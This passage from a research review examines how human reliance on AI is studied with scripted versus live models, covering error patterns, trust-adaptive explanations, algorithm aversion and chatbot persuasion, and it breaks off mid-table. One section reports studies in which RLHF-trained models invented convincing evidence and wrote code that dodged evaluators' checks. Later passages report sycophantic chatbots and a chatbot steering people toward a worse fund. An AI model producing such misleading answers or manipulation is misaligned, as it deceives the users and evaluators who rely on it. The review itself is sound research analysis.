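These workers had better conditions for learning than most users of a real system, because they found out after every round whether they had been right. Someone who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer may never find out that it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as probable spammers. Some of them may have tried and failed to learn the rule, so removing them probably made learning look easier than it is.

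Users who understand a failure rule can prevent the failure as well as reject bad advice. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes strategy-game AIs with planted failure rules. One stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of Marines. Players who understood this rule could position their own units to draw enemies out of that quarter.

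Users can't learn where a system fails if researchers create its errors by flipping answers at random, so an experiment that does this will underestimate how well experienced users work with a system that has a few simple weak spots. Language models may not have such simple weak spots. If changing one word can turn a right answer into a wrong one, users will find it hard to describe where the model fails, even though its errors aren't random. An update may also change where it fails, a problem that *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) set out to address. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) noted that little research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

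### Errors that training makes more convincing

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, and training makes the model give more answers like the ones they rated highly. If the raters overlook certain mistakes, training can make the model better at producing mistakes that people overlook.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two tasks. In the first, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The model had first been trained to imitate the human debaters from the New York University experiment. Thirty-five evaluators, including teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the story, but at about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000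 words) it was too long to read in that time. In the second task, a model wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to test each one.

RLHF needs far more ratings than people can supply, so the researchers used automatic substitutes. For the stories, they tried one reward model that imitated human judgments of similar arguments and another that imitated general chatbot ratings. They rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, covering 250 questions per task.

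| | Stories, specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All judgments that were mistaken, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All judgments that were mistaken, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Training barely made the answers more accurate, but on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators approved of its answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often afterward. Its wrong answers to these questions had become more convincing, since the increase can't come from the model having fixed its easy errors and kept the hard ones.

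Before training, the story model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and avoided the errors that evaluators checked for first. On one problem, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58 percent.

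When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead of for winning approval, people accepted their wrong answers far less often. They also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It almost perfectly recognised faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but did hardly better than chance on the errors that had emerged from RLHF. Software that can find deliberate flaws may therefore be no better than people at finding those that nobody intended.

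Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, dispute that this was ordinary training. They found that the code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable, so the model in training usually couldn't find the right answer. The reward model received none of the story and couldn't recognise a right answer, so it could reward answers only for being plausible.

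Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, using full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the remaining errors had become more convincing. The code for the programming experiment also cut some texts short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that experiment.

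In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published alongside their criticism, Wen and colleagues say that cutting texts is common outside the largest companies. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate human raters who don't have time to read it.

The figures for the stories are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They do show how convincing wrong answers can become when the people rewarding them cannot check them. The programming figures are better evidence about training under more usual conditions. *When Your AIs Deceive You* adds theoretical support by proving that when evaluators see only part of what happens, RLHF can go wrong in two ways if developers use it improperly, and one of them is deception.

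### Bugs that people inserted and bugs that people caught

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested reviewers on both inserted and natural errors. They had trained a language model, CriticGPT, to find bugs in ChatGPT's code. For one test set, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and check that an AI reviewer missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The other set contained ChatGPT's own bugs, taken from answers that a human rater had criticised.

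The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch. But neither set was a fair sample of ChatGPT's errors. The programmers had designed the inserted bugs to escape notice, and the test included only natural bugs that someone had already noticed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that inserted errors are generally harder to spot than natural ones.

The choice of bugs also affected how good CriticGPT looked. People preferred its reviews to human ones more than 80 percent of the time when the bugs were inserted, but 63 percent of the time when they were natural. A study with only inserted bugs would have correctly found that people preferred CriticGPT's reviews, but would have exaggerated how strongly.

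The ranking of two AI reviewers depended even more on whether bugs were inserted or natural. The basic version of CriticGPT missed fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT, but its reviews of natural bugs could be less thorough. This was partly because most of its training examples contained inserted bugs, and it had learned to leave out kinds of errors that were rare among them. It was also more cautious and had received less training than ChatGPT, which contributed to the difference. It did better on both kinds of bug than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

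McAleese and colleagues also found natural errors that people had missed. They ran CriticGPT on answers, mostly not code, that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people checked the answer again with its review, and they lowered the rating substantially in 24 percent of these cases. When a second person rated supposedly flawless answers without this help, the rating dropped that much in only 6 percent of cases. The two groups of answers differed, because the first included only those CriticGPT had flagged, and its reviews may have led some people to see problems that weren't there. Still, some of the errors were probably real, and an experiment that takes its natural errors from users' complaints would miss them.

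Researchers who insert errors into real model output also have to deal with the errors already in it. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested AI judges on answers to questions for which the researchers had planted a false claim. Some judges flagged answers that had avoided the planted claim. People reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and found another, real error in 22 of the answers. In a user study, a participant who noticed such an error and rejected the answer would count as underrelying on good advice.

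### What a script can copy

Researchers can copy most features of a model's errors if they have enough information about the model.

| Feature | How to copy it | What the researchers need |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Preset the share of wrong answers | The model's accuracy on the task |
| Type | Draw errors from a repository in realistic proportions | A sample of the model's errors, sorted by type |
| Clustering | Make the script wrong on the cases the model gets wrong | The model's answers to the same cases |
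| Overlap with users' errors | As for clustering, with a check against people's unaided answers | The model's answers and people's answers |
| Power to convince | Test many candidate errors on people and select among them | How often people accept the model's own errors |

Researchers generally have to run a real model to reproduce anything about its errors beyond their rate, and replaying its output is then usually easier than imitating it. If the system doesn't exist yet, they can use another system's errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports correlations that suggest choosing a model of similar capability, because a frontier model's errors had little in common with those of open-weight models.

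Researchers have the most trouble copying how convincing a model's errors are, because developers mostly remove the obvious errors, which are the ones people report. Suppose a model makes 100 errors. Half are obvious, and users accept 10 percent of them. The other half are subtle, and users accept 80 percent of them, so users accept 45 errors. If developers then remove 40 of the obvious errors, users accept 41 of the remaining 60. Researchers who lowered the error rate in their script to match, but kept the old mix of obvious and subtle errors, would predict only 27.

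Researchers could imitate this selection by writing many wrong answers, showing them to a first group of people and keeping those that most people accept. The programmers who inserted bugs for McAleese and colleagues did something similar with an AI reviewer. But this procedure can easily select errors that are more deceptive than the model's own. To know when to stop, researchers would also have to show people the model's natural errors and compare how often they accept each kind. They would have to find those natural errors by checking the model's answers against an independent source, because people report only the errors they notice.

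## Experiments on trust and reliance, repeated with live models

A scripted reliance experiment should be easy to repeat with a live model. The participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice and answers again, so the AI only has to supply one answer per question. Researchers can keep the questions, the screen and the payments the same and change only the source of the advice. Few have done so, but in *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested a way of improving people's reliance on a simulated AI, then tested it again with a live language model.

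### Counting switches

In the earlier example with 20 hotel reviews, the participant first disagreed with the AI on eight, then switched to its answer four times when the AI was right and twice when it was wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason analyse only such disagreements, because people almost always keep an answer that the AI agrees with. Their measures give these results for this participant.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
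|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | Switches ÷ all disagreements | 6 ÷ 8 = 75% |
| Overreliance | Switches to wrong advice ÷ disagreements in which the AI is wrong | 2 ÷ 3 = 67% |
| Underreliance | Refusals of right advice ÷ disagreements in which the AI is right | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% |
| Total inappropriate reliance | Overreliance + underreliance | 87% |

The two earlier ways of counting gave 75 and 25 percent overreliance for the same behaviour. The last measure in the table adds two percentages with different denominators, so it can reach 200 percent.

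A live model may make the same errors as the user, so leaving out cases where the two agree makes overreliance harder to measure. In the earlier example of 100 cases, correlated errors cut the number of usable cases from 14 to five. A repeat with a live model might therefore need nearly three times as many participants to measure overreliance as precisely.

### Explanations that depend on trust

Srinivasan and Thomason expected people who distrust an AI to reject too much good advice, and people who trust it highly to accept too much bad advice. To counter this, they had the AI argue for its answer when the user's trust was low and give reasons to doubt the answer when trust was high.

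The experiments used two tasks. In one, people with at least an undergraduate degree answered school science questions with two options each, and got 67 percent right without help. In the other, doctors chose among four diagnoses for an invented patient, and got 74 percent right. Each participant did 30 problems. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

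For each problem, the researchers' software randomly drew a confidence score between 50 and 95 percent, then made the simulated AI's answer correct with that probability. A second version of the AI displayed scores higher than its actual chance of being right. The first version was right on 71 percent of the problems and the second on 64 percent. Because the software decided separately for each problem whether the AI would be right, the AI could contradict itself on two nearly identical questions, which Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge is unrealistic.

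In a first experiment without explanations, trust strongly predicted whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnoses. They accepted 26 percent of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise. This does not show that trust caused the behaviour, because doctors who are unsure of themselves, for example, may both trust an AI more and switch more often.

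The next experiments had 30 people per group for the science questions and 20 doctors per group for the diagnoses. GPT-4o had written explanations in advance for every option, including the wrong ones. Some participants saw a supporting explanation only when their last trust rating was below 5. In those moments, underreliance was 13 to 31 percent lower than among people who saw no explanations. Other participants saw a counter-explanation only when their rating was above 8, and their overreliance in those moments was 10 to 23 percent lower. Showing the explanations every time helped less, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions less accurate.

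The live stage used only the science questions because the researchers had trouble finding more doctors. Two new groups of 30 people got advice from LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. The model worked through each question ten times. Its most common answer became the advice, and the share of attempts that gave this answer became the confidence score. In one group, people with low trust also saw reasoning from an attempt that supported the advice, and people with high trust saw reasoning from an attempt that reached the other answer.

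| When trust was | Measure | No explanations | Explanations by trust | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Underreliance | 65.1% | 44.4% | −20.7 |
| Above 8 | Overreliance | 56.4% | 42.4% | −14.0 |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Total inappropriate reliance | 83.5% | 68.2% | −15.3 |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Correct final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% | +9.4 |

All four changes went in the same direction as with the simulated AI, and the benefit did not noticeably shrink. The live reductions in underreliance and overreliance fall inside the earlier ranges if those ranges are in percentage points. If they are relative changes, the live reductions of 32 and 25 percent are slightly above them. The comparison is rough because each of the earlier experiments used only one type of explanation.

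The result is encouraging because the stages differed so much. The live model made its own errors, its confidence came from how consistently it answered, and its explanations were its own reasoning rather than arguments GPT-4o wrote to be convincing.

The evidence from live models is thin, however, and Srinivasan and Thomason give no significance test for it. If each group made 50 decisions in which trust was high and the model was wrong, each by a different person, the 14-point drop in overreliance would have a standard error of about 10 points. Many of the decisions came from the same people, which probably makes the error larger. In the simulated experiments, most of the low-trust and high-trust groups had fewer than ten people who had made at least three of the relevant decisions.

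Both stages also compare people only at moments of low or high trust, and the explanations can change who has such moments. If supporting explanations raise the trust of the people who are easiest to persuade, the remaining low-trust moments come from people who are harder to persuade. The groups compared at those moments may then differ, even though random assignment made them alike at the start.

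The counter-explanations had a weakness that did not appear in the simulation, where GPT-4o had written one for every option. The live model could supply one only if at least one of its ten attempts had reached the other answer. If each attempt has a 90 percent chance of giving the same answer, all ten agree about 35 percent of the time, and at 97 percent they agree about 74 percent of the time. When all ten agreed, people with high trust saw no warning, even if the answer was wrong. A better model would be unanimous more often, so this method would not warn users about the errors the model makes most consistently.

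The live stage tested only some of the findings from the simulation. It had only two groups, so it could show that explanations adapted to trust were better than none, but not that they were better than explanations shown every time. That comparison still depends on the simulated AI, as does the finding that a forced ten-second pause reduced overreliance when trust was high. Participants also couldn't ask the live model questions, so the experiment tested natural errors and natural confidence, but not how people rely on a model that answers follow-up questions.

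### Errors on easy and hard diagrams

Language models sometimes fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones people find hard. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, studied whether this makes people less willing to rely on them. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written descriptions. The simplest diagram had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork.

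The researchers decided in advance which diagrams the tool would get wrong. Each participant saw one, three or five errors, an error rate of 10, 30 or 50 percent. Half of the groups saw errors on the simplest diagrams, and the other half saw them on the most complex. The researchers also ordered the diagrams roughly from simplest to most complex, or the reverse, to make the pattern easier to notice.

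To measure reliance, Anthis and colleagues then asked participants to bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. A successful diagram earned 50 cents. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid it and wrote their own description for the tool. With this procedure, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth. Participants did not see whether their descriptions had worked until the end, so they could judge the tool only by what they had watched earlier.

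Participants who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen would value the chance at 45, 35 or 25 cents. The bids fell by 6 cents while this value fell by 20. Part of the reason may be that success also depended on how well people wrote the descriptions, and they could learn little about that from the earlier errors.

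Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The uncertainty range for this difference runs from bids about 1 cent higher with easy errors to 3 cents lower. Two extra errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, so the experiment can't rule out that making errors on easy diagrams instead of hard ones matters as much as making two more errors.

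In the questionnaires, however, people who had seen errors on easy diagrams lowered their ratings of how useful AI is to them more than people who had seen errors on hard ones did (significant in a one-sided test). In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that such people have weaker expectations of what an AI will get wrong.

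Anthis and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with a live model, and the pattern of errors is the most likely reason their results would not carry over to one. Their tool failed either on small diagrams or on big ones, and a participant who noticed the rule could predict the next failure equally well in either case. Anthis and colleagues expect people to rely less on a tool whose errors depend on something harder to notice, such as an unusual character in a label. If a live model's errors are like that, failures on easy tasks may well put people off because the failures are unpredictable, not because the tasks are easy.

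### One assistant with three levels of accuracy

People use the same chatbot for many tasks, and it may be much better at some than at others. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied whether people judge it afresh for each task. They gave 240 people a simulated assistant for three tasks in random order. It was right on 30 percent of grammar questions, 60 percent of travel plans and 90 percent of questions about pictures.

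This experiment measured delegation. Ten times per task, participants decided whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them, without first seeing its answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

People carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. Each 10-point increase in their estimate of its accuracy at the end of one task went with a starting estimate about 3 points higher on the next. Part of this link could come from some people giving higher ratings throughout, but the order of the tasks was random, and the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted starting estimates when the researchers left people's earlier estimates out of the analysis.

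Within a task, people changed their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction but too little. Biswas and colleagues compared them with someone who follows the rules of probability. If that person thinks the AI is right 60 percent of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it get six of ten answers right, one wrong answer should lower their estimate to 6 out of 11, or 54.5 percent. The participants moved only about half as far, which in this example would be a drop of less than 3 points instead of 5.5.

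Whether such caution is a mistake depends on where the errors occur. Biswas and colleagues put them at random places within each task, so every error was equally good evidence about the next answer. If a live model fails only on sentences with a rare idiom, one failure is weak evidence of how it will handle ordinary sentences, and a user who hardly reacts to it may be right.

Biswas and colleagues list several limits in their study. They scripted the answers because a live model's accuracy varies with the wording of the request and would not stay at a chosen level. Participants learned the right answer immediately, which users of real systems often do not. Participants made a single choice each time and could not question the AI or edit its work. The tasks differed in difficulty as well as in the AI's accuracy.

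The grammar task had another problem. Participants had to say whether a sentence was correct, and because that question has only two answers, an AI that is right 30 percent of the time does worse than chance. A product that bad would be unlikely to reach users. The finding that people carry their opinions of an AI across tasks may still hold, because it does not depend on any one level of accuracy. Biswas and colleagues think that chatbots which combine many abilities in one interface further encourage this carryover. But the experiment provides no useful estimate of how often people would give a real chatbot their grammar questions.

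### Avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err

Some experiments that used scripted systems or prepared advice have become standard references. Other researchers have repeated them through direct replications, which follow the original procedure, and conceptual replications, which test the same claim with a different procedure.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported five experiments on forecasting. Participants watched a statistical algorithm, a person, both, or neither make forecasts. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or on the person's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

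*Selecting a study for replication*, a teaching page that prepares students to repeat one of these experiments, mentions at least one existing replication of it and an extension of the paper by Jung and Seiter. Conceptual replications give more detail. In a forecasting experiment reported in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, people did not generally prefer human advice to automated advice, but after receiving bad advice they cut their use of the automated adviser significantly more than their use of the human one. *Watch Me Improve* (2021) similarly found no difference between human and algorithmic advisers that were new to participants, but did find one between familiar advisers that made errors. The difference disappeared when the adviser showed that it could learn.

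Both experiments support the claim that people lose more trust in an algorithm than in a person after seeing it make a mistake, but neither shows that people dislike algorithms in general. Neither experiment used a language model as the adviser, and the effect might be weaker with one for two reasons. People can see whether a forecast was right, but they may never discover a chatbot's mistake, in which case it can't reduce their trust. Unlike a scripted adviser with fixed answers, a live chatbot can also correct itself when challenged, which may make it look as if it is learning.

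The newer experiments on errors don't settle this. Participants in the diagram experiment bid less after seeing more errors, and users of the three-task assistant lowered their estimates after each error. But nobody in either experiment saw a person make the same mistakes, so the results show only that people react to errors, as they would with a human adviser.

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) studied algorithm aversion using language models in place of human participants. They investigated how the models weigh information from humans and from algorithms. The study doesn't test how people treat a live model, although in a list of replications it could easily be mistaken for one that does.

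### Preferring advice from an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. In experiments with numerical estimates and with forecasts of song popularity and romantic attraction, lay people followed advice more closely if they thought it came from an algorithm. The two findings are compatible if people start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see them make errors. The preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did.

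*Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) tested the preference with replayed output. GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, had answered 688 multiple-choice questions from 25 school and university subjects. Then 118 students at the University of California, Berkeley, answered some of the same questions, saw the model's answers and revised their own. Half of the advice was labelled "AI chatbot" and half "expert", and some students also saw the model's written reasoning.

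Students gave each possible answer a probability, so Zhang could measure how far the advice moved them. For example, a student who raises the probability of answer B from 20 to 60 percent because the adviser chose it has moved 40 of the 80 points available, and so has given the advice a weight of 50 percent.

The label made no significant difference. Among students who saw no reasoning, those whose advice was labelled "expert" gave it about 3 points less weight than those whose advice was labelled "chatbot", with a standard error of 6 points. This is compatible with no preference, but also with students giving the chatbot-labelled advice 14 points more weight. Students who had used chatbots before gave more weight to advice with the chatbot label, so the result may also have depended on how new ChatGPT was in April 2023. The "expert" label would also have been less convincing if students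 recognised the written reasoning as a chatbot's.

In a later experiment, Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, had people evaluate answers to economic questions and varied the information they had about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. This experiment also found no systematic preference for either source.

All of these experiments vary what people believe about the source of the advice, and it is reasonable to use prepared advice for this. If people talked to a live model and a live expert instead, the speed, length and content of the replies would differ too. Such a study would better show which adviser people follow in practice, but it couldn't show how much of the difference comes from the label. Zhang's recorded answers are more useful for measuring the label's effect.

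### Stated and observed accuracy

Researchers can tell participants how accurate an AI is or let them observe its accuracy themselves. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach studied both in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019). Several later experiments examine observed accuracy but use other procedures, so they are conceptual tests at best.

Zhang's experiment is the most realistic of these, because the advice came from a real model and students learned after each question whether it had been right. Zhang used that record to estimate how accurate each student believed the adviser to be. For every 10 points of believed accuracy, students put 6 points more weight on the advice when the adviser was labeled a "chatbot" and 5 points more when it was labeled an "expert". Zhang describes the effect as stronger for the chatbot, but the 1-point difference is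 smaller than its standard error. In a further analysis, the label did affect how students responded to whether the latest advice had been right.

Students still underused the model. Zhang calculated that they gave its advice less than half the weight it deserved. The people who bid for the diagram tool and those who used the three-task assistant also responded too little to the accuracy they observed. The three experiments used different measures and different AIs, so the shared direction of their results deserves more weight than any of the percentages.

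The same observed accuracy can lead to different levels of trust. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people a simulated classifier that labelled 14 images. In most groups it raised one false alarm, on the first image, the last or one in between, and in the rest it made no mistakes. Trust depended on the timing and severity of the error as well as the number of errors. Freel and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by arranging a demonstration to end well. The order of errors is therefore part of the treatment in a scripted experiment. Because that order is usually accidental with a live model, researchers who want to compare the two should vary it in the script.

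The effect of stated accuracy is harder to isolate in these newer experiments. Anthis and colleagues let participants watch the tool work and then showed them a summary of its error rate, so what people read always agreed with what they had seen. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, the AI that overstated its confidence produced the most moments of low trust, but it was also wrong more often than the other version. Either its overconfidence or its errors could explain the distrust.

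With scripted advice, researchers can change the stated accuracy and keep the advice the same, or do the reverse. A live model has one true accuracy on a given set of questions, so telling groups different figures means lying to some of them, as in the experiment that Collins criticised. Replaying a model's output partly solves this problem. If the model scored 60 percent on one set of questions and 90 percent on another, researchers can give each group a different set and its true figure. They would also have to check that people find the two sets equally hard, since Zhang's students put more weight on advice about subjects they didn't know.

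## Persuasion by fixed text, live conversation and long exposure

Prepared advice can replace a live model fairly well when the AI gives only one answer per question. Persuasion usually takes more than one message, and a fixed text can't answer objections. Several research groups have therefore compared fixed texts with live models by giving some participants a text to read and others a chatbot to talk to.

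### A short message and a nine-minute chat

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared a fixed message with a live conversation as part of three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. Some then read a 200-word message written by a language model, and others chatted with the model while it tried to persuade them. The conversation moved opinion more than the message did, by 2.94 points with GPT-4o and 3.60 points with GPT-4.5. These are gains of 41 and 52 percent, which implies that the messages moved opinion by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. A researcher who tested only the message would have correctly identified the direction of the chatbot's effect but measured only about 70 percent of its size.

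The two groups also received very different amounts of argument. The persuasive chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes, while most people can read a 200-word message in about a minute. The comparison shows that a chat persuades people more than a short message does, but this could be because the model adapts its replies or simply because the chat contains more argument.

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, found almost no difference between the effects of fixed text and live conversation. They asked 200 people five policy questions in Hebrew, such as whether to tax fatty food. Fifty people read a paragraph by GPT-4 on each question, and another 50 discussed the questions with a GPT-4 chatbot on the messaging app Telegram. People changed 18.4 percent of their yes-or-no answers after reading and 19.2 percent after chatting. In two more groups, people changed 21.2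 percent of their answers after reading a human's text and 23.6 percent after talking with a human.

Havin and Kleinman interpret their statistical tests as strong support for no difference, but their experiment was too small to rule out the British result. Each group gave 250 answers. Even if these were all independent, the 0.8-point difference would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from 6 points in favor of the text to almost 8 in favor of the chat. A gain of 41 percent would be 7.5 points here, just inside that range. The actual range is wider because answers from the same person are not independent.

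The measure also makes a difference between the chat and the text hard to detect. Havin and Kleinman counted every changed answer, including changes away from the partner's view, and they had no group that only answered the questions twice. If people would change 10 percent of their answers anyway, the text would account for only 8.4 points. A chat that was 41 percent more persuasive would then add 3.4 points, which an experiment of this size would usually miss. The chatbot's opinions were also random, so some already matched the participant's and left nothing to change.

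The amount of argument per question is a more likely explanation than language or topic. Each Hebrew chat had to cover all five questions, and a second model shortened the chatbot's messages and matched them to the user's style, while the readers got a full paragraph on every question. In the British experiments, the whole conversation was about one issue. GPT-4 may argue less well in Hebrew than in English, and Havin and Kleinman had picked questions on which people were divided and confident in their views, but either of these would probably weaken the paragraphs as well as the chat.

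In a larger American experiment, *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (2026), Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues tried to protect 5,432 registered voters against false rumours by refuting the rumours before people read them. An AI system delivered the same information either as an article or in a chat. Both formats reduced belief by similar amounts, although the chat may have raised general trust in elections more. Only one participant in ten got an article, so the experiment could have detected a large difference between the formats but not a small one. Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found that interaction with an AI was not much more persuasive than a single generic message.

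Together, these results suggest that a chat's advantage comes largely from how much information it gives people. In the British experiments, the versions of the AI that made more checkable claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. Giving the model details about the participant, such as their initial opinion and reasons for it, added only 0.43 points. But even without these details, the model could read and answer what participants wrote, so this figure does not measure the whole benefit of adapting to them.

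*Just the Facts* (2026) reports similar evidence from conversations in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The effect became clearly weaker only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. Asking the AI to be brief cut what it wrote from 1,226 to 588 words and its claims by about a third, with no detectable loss of persuasive effect. So information seems to be necessary, but more of it does not always help.

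Researchers could separate the effect of information from that of adaptation by showing one person's conversation to somebody else. The second person would see the same claims in the same order, but as replies to another person's objections. If the live chat persuaded people more than the transcript did, adaptation would be the likely reason, although taking part in a conversation may also hold attention better than reading one. Until someone does this, researchers who must use fixed text can get closer to a live model by giving the text as much information as a chat. They also need many different texts, because a single message cannot represent a whole class of messages.

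### A person in the model's place

In a Wizard-of-Oz study of persuasion, a hidden person would argue in the AI's place. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) was not such a study, but its results show how much one would underestimate the persuasiveness of current models. Participants discussed British policies by text with either an AI or a person, without being told which. The human persuaders included random members of the public, the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional fundraising canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. All except the random group competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

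The debaters later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations.

| Persuader | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) | Human effect as a share of AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 | 36% |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 54% |
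| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 | 56% |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 64% |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 70% |

The last column follows from the other two. A research assistant without special training would probably be closest to the top row and miss almost two thirds of the effect, and even a champion debater would miss about a third.

The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the message length and speed of a debater. The debaters had written 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. With these limits, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and participants found its arguments weaker and thought it seemed more human.

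Speed and length changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. A wizard could simulate a model that developers restrict to short, slow replies, but only if the wizard is an excellent debater. A wizard with a library of prepared paragraphs might come closer to an unrestricted model. The experiment couldn't test this because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages.

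People were also less persuasive than an AI in a study of financial decisions. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. Human advisers paid for success also steered participants, but significantly less.

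The gap in persuasiveness between people and models is fairly recent. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded people about as well as a three-minute video of a teacher, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than real campaign advertisements. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le tested newer models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than advertisements. When a study uses a person to simulate a model, the correction for this therefore depends on the model, and will probably be too small for later ones.

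Participants also have to believe that the wizard is an AI, and this belief may itself affect persuasion. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. The topics included whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who thought their partner was an AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine.

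The 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues included a similar test on a more divisive question, whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it identified itself as a human or an AI. The result rules out a difference larger than about 18 percent of the chatbot's effect. Perhaps people defend a political opinion against a machine as readily as against a person, but give up an opinion more easily when they care little about the subject.

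Other beliefs about the source can also affect political persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced persuasion by 28 percent. People who had read the warning pushed back more and engaged less receptively. In a live conversation, a belief about the AI changes what the user writes, and the model responds to that. An experiment with fixed text can measure how a warning changes the way people read the text, but it can't measure any effect of this exchange.

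### Flattery in written scenarios and live chats

More adaptive replies are not always associated with larger effects. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied AI models that take the user's side in personal conflicts. In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict in which most human readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either supported or disagreed with the narrator, and answered questions as if they were the narrator. In another, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a live model that the researchers had made either flattering or more critical.

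The table shows how much the flattering AI changed people's average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, compared with the other AI.

| Rating | Written scenario | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
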